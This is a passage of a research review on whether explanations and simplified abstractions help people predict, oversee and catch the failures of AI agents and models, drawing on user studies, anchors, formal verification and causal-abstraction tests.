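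This is evidence that both kinds of summary carry useful information, since someone without a summary could only have guessed. But guessing is a modest standard to beat here, because one of the three agents acted at random and should be easy to tell apart from the other two, which were trained to reach the door efficiently.

The preference for text is weaker evidence. One of the two agents in the rating part was the goal-directed agent, and its published summary wrongly describes its range of vision as limited. One participant praised the text for explaining why an agent sometimes turned unexpectedly, but the language model had only the log, so any reason it gave was a guess that participants could not easily check.

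### Predicting the next answer or action

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the widest gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 28 volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one phase they saw only the question and answer, and in the next they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its answer.

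With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct answers out of 700 (100 questions of each of seven types), and Hong and Roth report no significance test for it. Some of the added confidence may have come from practice, because the phase with explanations came later.

The type of follow-up question mattered more than the explanation did. When the follow-up repeated the original question with a supporting fact added, participants predicted the model's answer with 76% accuracy without explanations and 82% with them. When it changed an assumption behind the original question, such as by supposing that CT scans were free for everyone, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. Many participants predicted that the model would repeat its earlier answer,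 which works for a near-paraphrase but not when the premise has changed. The explanations often didn't mention the condition that had changed. In a few cases, a participant abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

Hong and Roth read their results more favorably, concluding that self-explanations can help people understand a model's behavior even if they don't faithfully report how the model reached its answer. Accuracy did rise or hold steady for six of the seven types of question. Explanations also improved the accuracy of two language models acting as judges on the same task, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. With explanations, the judges were also less likely to repeat GPT-4's original answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

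The judges' gains are less impressive than they look, because the judges could decline to answer and the scoring counted this as an error. With GPT-4's explanations, the weaker judge attempted 16 to 37 percentage points more of the questions, depending on their type, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted changed by only −3 to +7 points. Most of its improvement therefore came from answering more questions, which looks rather like the rise in human confidence. Answering more was reasonable for the judge, since it was right on 82% to 88% of the questions it attempted. The human participants had to answer every question, so they could improve only by predicting better.

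#### Describing an agent well and predicting it badly

A two-hour laboratory study gives better evidence that explanations can improve a mental model. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues described it briefly in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and fully in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course. An agent trained on 30,000 games controlled a tank, and at each of 14 decisions it had to attack an object in one of four parts of the map. Students predicted the target before seeing what the agent did. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

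One group saw no explanation. Other groups saw saliency maps, bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action, or both. Students saw the explanation only after making their prediction, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored the descriptions. A full score of 100 required four basic points: the agent acts consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

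Students who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw none. The published test statistics imply a substantial average gap of about 23 points. The reward bars also showed things that were hard to learn by watching the agent. Only eight students noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its own side that it would not incur, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. The two groups with reward bars predicted this better than the other two at all three decisions where it came up.

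Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate of the four, and the group with no explanation was the most accurate. At two more, no group did better than guessing. No group improved over the 14 decisions.

In one decision, for example, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A student who saw no explanations predicted this correctly, reasoning that the target was the weakest. A student who saw both explanations predicted a different target, partly because they thought the agent attacks enemies with more health. According to the researchers' scoring guide, the agent does generally prefer those enemies, so the student had learned an accurate general rule but applied it to an exception.

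Anderson and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to too much information. Students with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The researchers had deliberately avoided simplifying the explanations, so the study is only indirect evidence about abstractions. In one respect it supports using them, because full detail was more than people could use. The researchers did not have time to ask students how confident they were, so nobody knows whether those with both explanations felt surer of their wrong predictions.

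### Using a description to get something done

Verma and colleagues used the game based on *The Legend of Zelda* to test whether their capability descriptions help people plan. In the study, 43 people read descriptions of six capabilities, such as defeating the monster Ganon, and another 41 read descriptions of the basic actions, which are single keystrokes. Both groups then saw five pairs of pictures, each showing a starting state and an end state, and chose the sequence that would take the agent from one to the other. Each question had five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

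People with capability descriptions were significantly faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers. Verma and colleagues report a significance test only for the time, and no measure of confidence. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the answer options differed between the groups and a sequence of capabilities is much easier to follow than a sequence of keystrokes. That ease is a benefit of abstraction, but the questions did not cover cases where a capability description might be wrong. They were also about how to reach a given state, not what the agent would do unprompted.

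Explanations can also help people use an AI's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results on this for two kinds of problem.

In the first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They first answered alone. They could then change their answer after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of it, either a heatmap or a paragraph from a language model.

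| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People were more accurate, but no more confident, after seeing the AI's answer. The explanation raised their confidence slightly but did not improve their accuracy. The gain in accuracy and the rise in confidence were both statistically significant. The explanation did not help people catch the AI's mistakes either, since their accuracy when the AI was wrong was about 34% both before and after they saw it. In a follow-up with 100 participants and harder puzzles, those who saw only the AI's answer did about as well as those who also saw an explanation, a heatmap or the AI's estimated probabilities.

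The other problems were logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 people into four equal groups and chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, lower than the AI alone. Those who also read its explanation scored 72.5%. They accepted more of its correct answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and corrected more of its mistakes (47.5% versus 27.5%). People who read explanations written by human experts scored 55.5%.

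Few studies of explanations find such a large gain, although with 20 people in each group its exact size is uncertain. The gain was probably large because an LSAT explanation is an argument that readers can check against the text of the question, whereas a paragraph about the position of shapes is harder to check against a picture. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause, because the two experiments also used different AI models. Participants in the LSAT experiment did not have to predict the AI, and their gains came from solving the problems better. An overseer reading an agent's account of its plan is in a similar position only if the account includes something the overseer can check. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

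### Why the results differ

Explanations worked best when they contained the information needed to answer the question. A clip of an agent chasing ghosts is good evidence about its goal, and a list of capabilities is useful for planning. A sentence such as "the agent moves left" is true but compatible with all four Ms. Pac-Man goals. People given that sentence had to infer the goal themselves, yet they were confident in more than half of their answers.

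People also did better on general questions than on questions about exceptions. They could describe the tank agent's main principles and match a summary to a video of typical play, but they did badly when they had to consider every route a specification allowed, a question whose premise had changed, or a decision that went against the agent's usual preference. An overseer deciding whether to approve an agent for use faces the harder kind of question, because approval depends on what the agent might do in the worst case.

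The form of an explanation had more effect on how people felt than on how well they did. They preferred English to formulas and text to video, but neither made them significantly more accurate. In the LSAT experiment, the explanations people rated clearest were also the most effective, so self-reports are not always misleading. But in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment the ratings did not match the results, and someone who collects only ratings can't tell whether they match.

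The studies also differ in what people were judging and what the researchers compared.

| Study | What people judged | Learned system? | Comparison | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Rules for routes in a grid game | No | Three formats | Recorded for each answer |
| Towers and colleagues | Four game-playing agents | Yes | Four kinds of explanation | Recorded for each answer |
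| Admoni and colleagues | Three agents in a small grid world | Two trained, one random | Text and video summaries | Recorded for each answer |
| Hong and Roth | GPT-4's answers | Yes, a language model | The same people without explanations | Recorded for each answer |
| Anderson and colleagues | A tank-controlling agent | Yes | A group without explanations | Not collected |
| Verma and colleagues | A game-playing agent | No, hand-written or search-based | Descriptions of keystrokes | Not reported |
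| Cohen and colleagues | Advice on puzzles and LSAT questions | Yes, but not an agent acting over many steps | AI answers without explanations | Recorded for the first set of visual puzzles |

Only two studies, one by Hong and Roth and one by Cohen and colleagues, measured the same people's confidence with and without an explanation. Both found that confidence rose more than accuracy, but they studied explanations of single answers. None of the experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning made that comparison, so it is plausible, but not directly tested, that a simplified description of such an agent inflates confidence. Repeating Anderson and colleagues' experiment with a confidence rating for each prediction would test this for their explanations. Adding a group that receives a short summary of the agent would extend the test to abstractions.

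## How overseers judge an agent when conditions change

Most experiments on explanations test people in the same conditions that the explanation came from. Few test how well people who have seen an agent in one set of conditions can judge it in another, as overseers may have to. The results of those few tests indicate that people often miss the change that matters, and that understanding the system better doesn't always help them notice it. But they don't show that people trust an AI system blindly whatever happens.

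### An agent that starts in a different room

In the most direct test, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal in a small grid of four connected rooms. The agent always started in the top-left room during training. It learned to do well from there but usually failed when it started in a different room. Someone who watches only ordinary runs will never see these failures, however carefully the clips are chosen, because the agent doesn't visit the other starting places.

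#### How the researchers made the clips

Their remedy was to steer the agent somewhere new and then let it carry on:

1. Run the agent as usual and pause it at a random moment.
2. Hand control to a second program, called an exploratory policy, which moves the agent for a fixed number of steps to a place it would not normally visit.
3. Give control back to the agent and let it act until the end of the run.
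4. Show people a video of what the agent did after it regained control.

Frost and colleagues call these clips counterfactual because they show what the agent would do if it found itself somewhere else. The reasoning behind them is easiest to see from the probability of a path $\tau$ through the grid:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p_0(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $P$ describes how the environment responds to each action. If the policy and the environment stay the same, new conditions can differ only in where the agent starts. Clips with the same mix of starting states as the new conditions will then show the same mix of behavior. Nobody knows the mix of starting states in advance, so the researchers made every reachable state equally likely.

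Frost and colleagues steered the agent instead of placing it somewhere directly, because this guarantees that it could really get there. This also limits the method. In CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, steering the character can't move the coin, so these clips would probably not have revealed that the agent ignores it. They also expect little benefit if the environment starts responding differently everywhere, for example if every floor became slippery.

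#### What viewers learned

Mechanical Turk participants each watched ten clips and then answered ten questions. One group saw random clips from ordinary runs. A second group saw ordinary clips containing the moments when the agent was most certain of its next action, a common way to choose highlights. The third group saw the counterfactual clips.

Some participants saw the agent in a new room and had to pick its real behavior from three videos. One of the two false videos always showed the agent reaching the goal, and the other showed it failing in a visibly different way. Other participants predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail from various rooms.

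| Clips shown | Picked the agent's real behavior | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Most certain moments | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Counterfactual | 36.4% | 69.0% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50% |

People who saw random clips picked the wrong video almost every time, which is far worse than chance. Frost and colleagues observed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere, which would have led them to pick the video in which the agent reached the goal.

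The counterfactual clips significantly improved accuracy on this task, but only to about the level of guessing, and each group had just ten people. On the other task, the groups did not differ significantly, and even the best score was unimpressive. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time if the questions were spread evenly over the rooms.

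This is good evidence that an accurate record of familiar behavior can be worse than no record once conditions change. It is less direct evidence about rules, diagrams or text, because viewers had to form their own description from the clips. The study also reports no measure of confidence. The exploratory policy was a hand-written program that could reach any part of a simple grid, and a learned policy might miss the places that matter.

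### When the agent changes and the world does not

Updating an agent can make an overseer's abstraction of it wrong even if the agent's environment stays the same. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can tell when their own feedback has made an agent worse.

The analysis covered 280 people who each supervised an agent on a small grid. The agent scored 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent on one board and corrected any action they disagreed with. The system then proposed the policy, from a small bank of trained policies, that matched the most corrections so far.

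Corrections on a few boards are a narrow basis for choosing a policy. In the group that had to accept every update, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board where the participant had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average score across 18 varied boards.

The researchers told participants that an update could help or harm, and divided them into four groups:

- **Notice only:** participants learned that the agent had changed, but saw no demonstration and could not refuse the update.
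- **Same board:** participants saw the old and new versions side by side on the board where they had given feedback.
- **Random board:** participants saw both versions on a board chosen at random.
- **Salient contrast:** participants saw both versions on the board where their scores differed most.

When an update lowered the agent's average score, people in the salient-contrast group correctly rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% in the same-board group. The same-board group did worse than the 50% expected by chance.

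The same-board group judged the agent well on the feedback board. When an update was helpful, they picked the version that did better on that board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the salient-contrast group. Their mistake was to treat one familiar board as a guide to the rest. They also gave significantly higher ratings when asked whether the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. The demonstrations did help with that, but they were not enough to judge the agent on other boards.

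By the end, the agents in the salient-contrast group scored an average of 9.77, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the notice-only group. Both differences were significant, but the notice-only group is a weak comparison because its members could not reject a bad update.

Participants then chose whether to let the agent play the next round or play it themselves, with a bonus that depended on the score. The salient-contrast group delegated to the agent significantly more often than the random-board group. It also delegated more often than the other two groups, but those differences fell just short of significance. In the salient-contrast group, people who delegated had higher-scoring agents than those who didn't, so their willingness to rely on the agent depended at least partly on how good it was. No other group showed this difference, which is a better sign than the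 higher rate of delegation because delegating more is not an improvement in itself.

To find the board with the greatest contrast, the system must score both versions according to what the user wants. A system that can do this could simply report which version has the higher average score. A single extreme board could mislead people if the new version were slightly better on most boards and much worse on that one. The method would be more useful if it worked without a known score, perhaps by finding boards where the two versions choose different actions.

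The study is fairly direct evidence about overseers because it involves trained agents and a real choice about whether to rely on them. However, participants again saw demonstrations instead of a written or drawn abstraction.

### Unusual cases and a formula people can read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on whether a better understanding of how a system works helps people catch its failures in new conditions. The experiments used a program that predicts apartment prices in New York City. The program is not an agent, and the formula participants saw was the whole program, so the evidence about abstractions is indirect. But it shows what happens when a description is completely accurate and the system it describes is wrong.

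Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some people could see the formula. The simpler of its two versions adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. This works reasonably well for ordinary apartments, but it prices an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than one of the same size with a single bathroom, because it doesn't account for how many bathrooms one bedroom can use.

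In the first experiment, people who saw the simpler formula best predicted the program's prices for ordinary apartments. For the three-bathroom apartment, however, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the program's inflated price than people who could not. A separate group without the program made the worst estimates for ordinary apartments but the best for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, produced much the same results.

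Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that a display full of numbers distracts people from the odd layout. The other is that participants' estimates may have been influenced by their earlier guesses. They had to guess the program's price before they saw it, and that guess stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the program would allow for the layout. Their guesses were therefore too low, but may have drawn their own estimates toward a more sensible price. People who could see the formula correctly expected an inflated price, and their estimates may have been drawn toward that.

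The later experiments help separate these explanations. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned anything about the program, and seeing the formula then made no significant difference to how much they corrected the program's mistakes. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the program's price, yet corrections were again smaller among people who saw the formula, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. The effect essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout, which suggests people had failed to notice it.

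Predicting a system and noticing its mistakes are therefore separate skills, and a description that improves the first may weaken the second. An overseer who knows the rule "stops for obstacles" can quickly work out what the rule implies for a wet floor, but the rule doesn't prompt them to look at the floor. The experiments used only three unusual apartments and one kind of formula, so other clear descriptions may not have this effect.

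### Groups missing from the training data

An agent may also encounter a whole class of cases that its training left out. To create this situation, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained a simple program on part of each of three datasets, then asked people to judge cases from that part and from the rest.

| Task | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
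|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant released before trial break the terms of release? | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | Aged 26 or over | Under 26 |
| Which of five professions does a person have, judging by a short biography? | At least 281 characters | Under 281 characters |

A change in the mix of inputs is often called covariate shift. *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also studies how people rely on a model under such a shift. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the shift lowered the programs' accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the two tasks about defendants and 7 on the one about professions.

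For each task, 1,296 people judged ten cases of each type. They were split evenly among six versions of the experiment. Three versions showed the program's prediction while people made their own. The other three showed no predictions at that stage, and one of them gave people no help from the program at any point.

#### Agreement with wrong predictions

In all six versions of the pretrial task, people agreed with the program's wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones. The same was true in three of the six versions of the reoffending task. If people trusted AI blindly, they should have accepted its mistakes equally often in both age groups.

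However, the drop also appeared among people who never saw the program's predictions. Their "agreement" only means they happened to give the same answer, so at least part of the drop probably comes from the cases themselves rather than from trust. All three versions that displayed predictions showed the drop in the pretrial task, but only one did in the reoffending task. In the pretrial task, people who saw the predictions also agreed less with the correct ones for younger defendants. This looks more like general caution than an ability to spot mistakes.

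The pattern reversed for biographies, where people agreed with the program slightly more often on short, out-of-distribution texts than on long ones. The gap was under four percentage points and statistically significant in only one version. Most of the evidence suggests that people agreed more often with the program's correct predictions and about as often with its wrong ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts gave people too little information to be confident, so they relied on the program. But without any help, people identified 68.4% of professions from the short biographies and only 63.5% from the long ones, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

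People with a program's help did not do significantly better than the program alone on out-of-distribution cases in any of the three tasks. They came closer to the program's performance than they had on familiar cases, partly because the program did worse on the out-of-distribution ones.

#### Explanations that people can explore

Some participants received interactive explanations, which let them change a defendant's age or number of earlier arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. This should help in unfamiliar conditions, because people can try cases they haven't been shown.

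Exploring the program this way did not make people significantly more accurate than those who saw the prediction with the important features highlighted, and it did not reduce their agreement with wrong predictions. But in both tasks about defendants, people who explored the program were more likely to say its help was useful. They were also more likely to list demographic features among the main influences on their decisions: age in the pretrial task, and race and sex in the reoffending task. Liu and colleagues worry that this kind of exploration may reinforce people's existing biases.

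The study is large and deliberately changes conditions, but it provides little evidence about abstractions of agents. Participants judged defendants and biographies one at a time and did not have to predict what an AI system would do over a series of steps.

### Drivers given an incomplete description

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so drivers have to know when to take over. The system follows rules that engineers wrote, but the driver is still its overseer and may have only seconds to correct it.

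Many drivers have a poor idea of what their car can do. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) says many users have a rudimentary mental model of the system and too much trust in it, because they don't know some or all of its limits. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Do I have it?* that many drivers still misjudge their vehicle's automation, and examine how drivers form beliefs about whether their car has a given assistance system.

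Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested what happens when drivers start with different descriptions of the same system. The experiment also appears in Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*. In it, 51 people drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks. They formed three groups of 17, and each group read a different account:

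- **Correct:** this account included the problems that drivers would meet.
- **Incomplete:** this account left those problems out and made the system sound ideal.
- **Incorrect:** this account added problems that never occurred.

During each drive, participants also worked on a visual side task. The researchers reasoned that drivers who expected trouble would pay less attention to this task, so slowing down on it would show that they were aware of the danger.

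Drivers with the correct account slowed down on the side task when the system was likely to reach one of its limits. Those with the incomplete account did so only on later drives, after the problem had surprised them once. Those with the incorrect account gradually forgot the problems that never occurred and were less alert to them by the second drive.

Trust rose steadily among drivers with the correct account, even though they met the same failures as everyone else. Drivers with the incorrect account trusted the system less at first, but their trust also rose. The incomplete account, which idealized the system, gave drivers a little extra trust at the start, when it was least deserved, but their trust fell throughout.

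Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an abstraction that omits its own limits. The system and the road were the same for everyone, only the text differed, and the researchers measured both what people did and what they believed. The results are partly reassuring, since all three groups' mental models moved toward that of the correctly informed group. But drivers with the incomplete account had to experience a failure before they learned to expect it, which is harmless in a simulator but might cause a crash on a highway.

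Beggiato concludes that in the long run, the more information drivers get about potential problems, the better. This seems to conflict with the apartment experiments, in which people who saw more of the program's workings corrected its mistakes less. The kind of information may explain the difference. Drivers who learn a system's limits know when to look up from what they're doing, but seeing a list of prices per bathroom doesn't prompt anyone to check the number of bedrooms. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

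People may forget parts of even a correct description. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 new users who read the owner's manual and then drove a real car along the same route ten times in two months. Trust, acceptance and learning leveled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. By then the drivers were comfortable with the system, but limits that they had read about no more than two months earlier and never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. The group was small and drove only one route, but the same thing happened in the simulator, and it resembles the forgetting that Javaux suspected in airline pilots.

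## Finding and stating where an abstraction holds

Drivers who had read an accurate list of their cruise control's limits were prepared before problems arose. Engineers could supply that list because they had written the system's rules. For a learned agent, someone has to discover the limits first. An abstraction's *scope* is the set of situations in which someone claims it holds, and its *coverage* is the share of situations that fall within that scope. Several methods search for a scope before anyone relies on the abstraction. They usually increase accuracy by reducing coverage, and the scope they find can be wrong.

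### Rules that carry their own conditions

An *anchor* is a rule that makes a prediction only when certain conditions hold. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, developed the idea for classifiers, such as a program that labels film reviews positive or negative. For the review "This movie is not bad," the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad." The program almost always labels reviews containing both words positive, and the anchor makes no prediction about other reviews. LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers, gives each word a weight. A reader who sees that "not" pushed this review toward "positive" may expect the same in "not good," where it does the opposite.

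Two quantities describe an anchor $A$ for a case $x$:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(x) = f(z)]\big] \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[A(z)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the program's answer, $D$ is a distribution of cases to test the rule on, and $A(z)$ is 1 if case $z$ meets the conditions and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of cases that get the same answer as $x$, among those that meet the conditions, so it is the rule's fidelity inside its scope. The best anchor is the rule with the greatest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%.

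There are far too many possible rules to test them all, so the search builds them up one condition at a time:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Make a set of candidates by adding one more condition that is true of $x$.
3. Draw cases that meet each candidate's conditions and see how the program answers. Concentrate the tests on the candidates that are hardest to separate, until the best ones are clear.
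4. Keep the ten best candidates and return to step 2. Of all the rules that very probably reach 95% precision, return the one with the greatest coverage.

The search always finds a rule, because one that lists every feature of the original case qualifies, but such a rule applies to almost no other cases. For one man whose predicted income was close to the program's dividing line, the anchor had nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and country.

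#### What readers did with anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted what a program would answer in new cases, before and after seeing explanations of its earlier answers. The researchers told them to answer only when very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. The table gives the share of cases that students answered and, in brackets, the share of those answers that were right.

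| Program's task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether someone has a high income | 79.6% (54.8%) | 89.2% (68.3%) | 43.1% (100%) |
| Predict whether a released prisoner is rearrested | 63.5% (83.1%) | 55.4% (98.1%) | 24.6% (97.8%) |
| Answer questions about a first picture | 39.8% (61.5%) | 71.5% (57.5%) | 31.9% (93.0%) |
| Answer questions about a second picture | 30.8% (68.4%) | 54.2% (76.3%) | 27.3% (98.9%) |

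Students with an anchor answered fewer questions but were nearly always right when they did. On the income task, students with LIME were right in about 61% of all cases and wrong in about 28%, while those with an anchor were right in 43% and wrong in none. Anchors are therefore better for an overseer who can examine the unanswered cases more closely, but possibly worse for one who has to guess every time. Students also worked faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income task compared with 28.5 with LIME.

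The advantage was uneven. After a second explanation on the income task, students with anchors answered more questions, but their accuracy fell to 87.4%, slightly below the 89.9% of those with LIME. A reader who has seen two rules may start to guess about cases that neither covers. On the rearrest task, students with anchors were much more accurate after two explanations, at 95.8% against 72.9% for those with LIME.

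Few of the experiments on explanations of agents let people decline to answer, so the study is a rare sign that a clear scope can help people recognize when they don't know the answer. However, it involved single classifications, and the new cases came from the same data as the old ones.

### How a stated scope can be wrong

For the warehouse robot, the rule "on dry floors, it stops for obstacles" is right 99% of the time when it applies. If the share of encounters on wet floors rises from 2% to 50%, the rule's precision stays at 99% and its coverage falls from 98% to 50%. Without the dry-floor condition, the rule's fidelity falls from 97.8% to 69.5%. In both cases the overseer lacks a reliable prediction for half of the encounters, but an overseer with the scoped rule knows that these are the ones on wet floors.

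A search for anchors might never produce that rule, though. With only 2% of encounters on wet floors, the rule with no conditions already has a precision of 97.8%, which is above the 95% threshold. No rule can have greater coverage, so it counts as the best anchor. The floor condition is needed only if the developer requires at least 98% precision or the test cases include many more wet floors.

Even the scoped rule may not keep its 99%. Suppose that on dry floors the robot always stops when its load is light but stops only half the time when its load is heavy, and that 2% of its loads are heavy. The rule's precision is then

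$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99$$

In a second warehouse, where every floor is dry and half the loads are heavy, precision falls to 75%. Coverage rises to 100%, which would reassure an overseer who watched only that figure. The stated precision was correct for the mix of loads in the first warehouse, but the rule does not mention loads.

The choice of test cases matters just as much for real anchors. To test a rule about a film review, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the words outside the rule for similar ones that played the same grammatical role, so the sentence stayed the same length. A reader can therefore learn little from the 95% threshold for "not bad" about a long review that contains those words once. For photographs, they kept the parts named in the anchor and laid another image over the rest. They call the resulting pictures bizarre and acknowledge that realistic test cases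 remain hard to find in some domains.

### Running the simplified model beside the full machine

Sampling finds the common mistakes first, because common situations make up most of the sample. Engineers who have a complete description of a machine can avoid this by checking every situation the machine can reach. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) proposes such a check for the simplified model of a machine that a user gets from a manual or a display.

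The check needs two diagrams of states and the events that lead from one to another. One shows the full machine, and the other, the user's model, shows the machine as the user understands it. A program starts both in matching states, applies each possible event to both, such as a button press or the aircraft reaching a set altitude, and records the resulting pairs of states. It repeats this from each new pair until no new ones appear. If the user's model puts the machine in one mode while the machine is in another, the program has found a divergence and the sequence of events that leads to it. The user's model may also lack a change that the machine can make, or include one that it cannot.

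Javaux's altitude switch is a simple test case. When a pilot presses it during an ordinary climb, the autopilot switches to "hold altitude," as the pilot's simplified model predicts. On the glide slope, the model predicts the same result, but the autopilot does not switch to "hold altitude." The program can find this error by checking a single press from the glide-slope state, however rarely pilots press the switch there.

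The two models don't have to match in every detail. A user's model can treat two modes as one if the user never needs to tell them apart, so the check depends on a list of the distinctions that matter for the user's task. If the list leaves out a distinction, the program will not report errors that involve it.

A clean result covers every sequence of events, however rare, unlike a fidelity figure measured on a sample. But it applies only to the description of the machine, which can be wrong, as the autopilot's manual sometimes was. The search can also be too large to run. A machine with 1,000 states and a user's model with 10 give at most 10,000 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly, but a network like the CoinRun agent's has far too many possible inputs. Checking a distilled decision tree instead, as Farooq and Iqbal did, adds the tree's own errors about the agent.

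### Testing an abstraction of a network's internals

A different approach is to check whether a network works the way an abstraction describes. Two methods of solving a task can give the same answers in every familiar case but different answers in new ones, so knowing which method a network uses might help an overseer predict what it will do in new cases. Most work on this has used networks that answer a single question, not agents that act over many steps.

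An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts. This correspondence, called an *alignment*, rarely links a variable to particular neurons, because networks tend to spread information over many of them. A common method, distributed alignment search, therefore rotates the network's internal state to find a few directions that carry the variable.

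#### Swapping part of one run into another

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) use a network that adds three numbers, $X + Y + Z$. The network might add $X$ and $Y$ first, or $Y$ and $Z$ first. Its answers are the same either way, so we can't tell which order it uses from its inputs and outputs alone.

An *interchange intervention* can. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one part of its internal state from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. Suppose the first input is 1, 2, 3 and the second is 4, 5, 9. What the network answers after the swap depends on what the copied part contains:

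| What the copied part contains | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| $X + Y$ | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 |
| $Y + Z$ | 1 + (5 + 9) = 15 |
| The whole sum | 18 |
| Nothing relevant | 6 |

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,\,s) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{s}(b)\big]$$

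Here $b$ is the first input, $s$ is the second, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs tested. $\mathcal{L}_s(b)$ is the network's answer after the swap, and $\mathcal{H}_s(b)$ is the algorithm's. The measure is a kind of fidelity that covers altered runs as well as ordinary ones.

Like fidelity, it applies only to a stated set of cases. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that a score depends both on the inputs and on how the researcher chooses the swaps. Swapping each variable with a probability of 10% tests a much milder claim than swapping each with a probability of 50%. The number of tests matters too. By a standard bound that makes no assumptions about how much the results vary, estimating a score to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes

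$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

swaps, and the researcher has to fix that number in advance. Asiaee also gives bounds that remain valid when people check the results as they come in, including a version that needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in experiments. All of these bounds deal with chance in the sampling. None of them covers inputs of a kind that the researcher never meant to sample.

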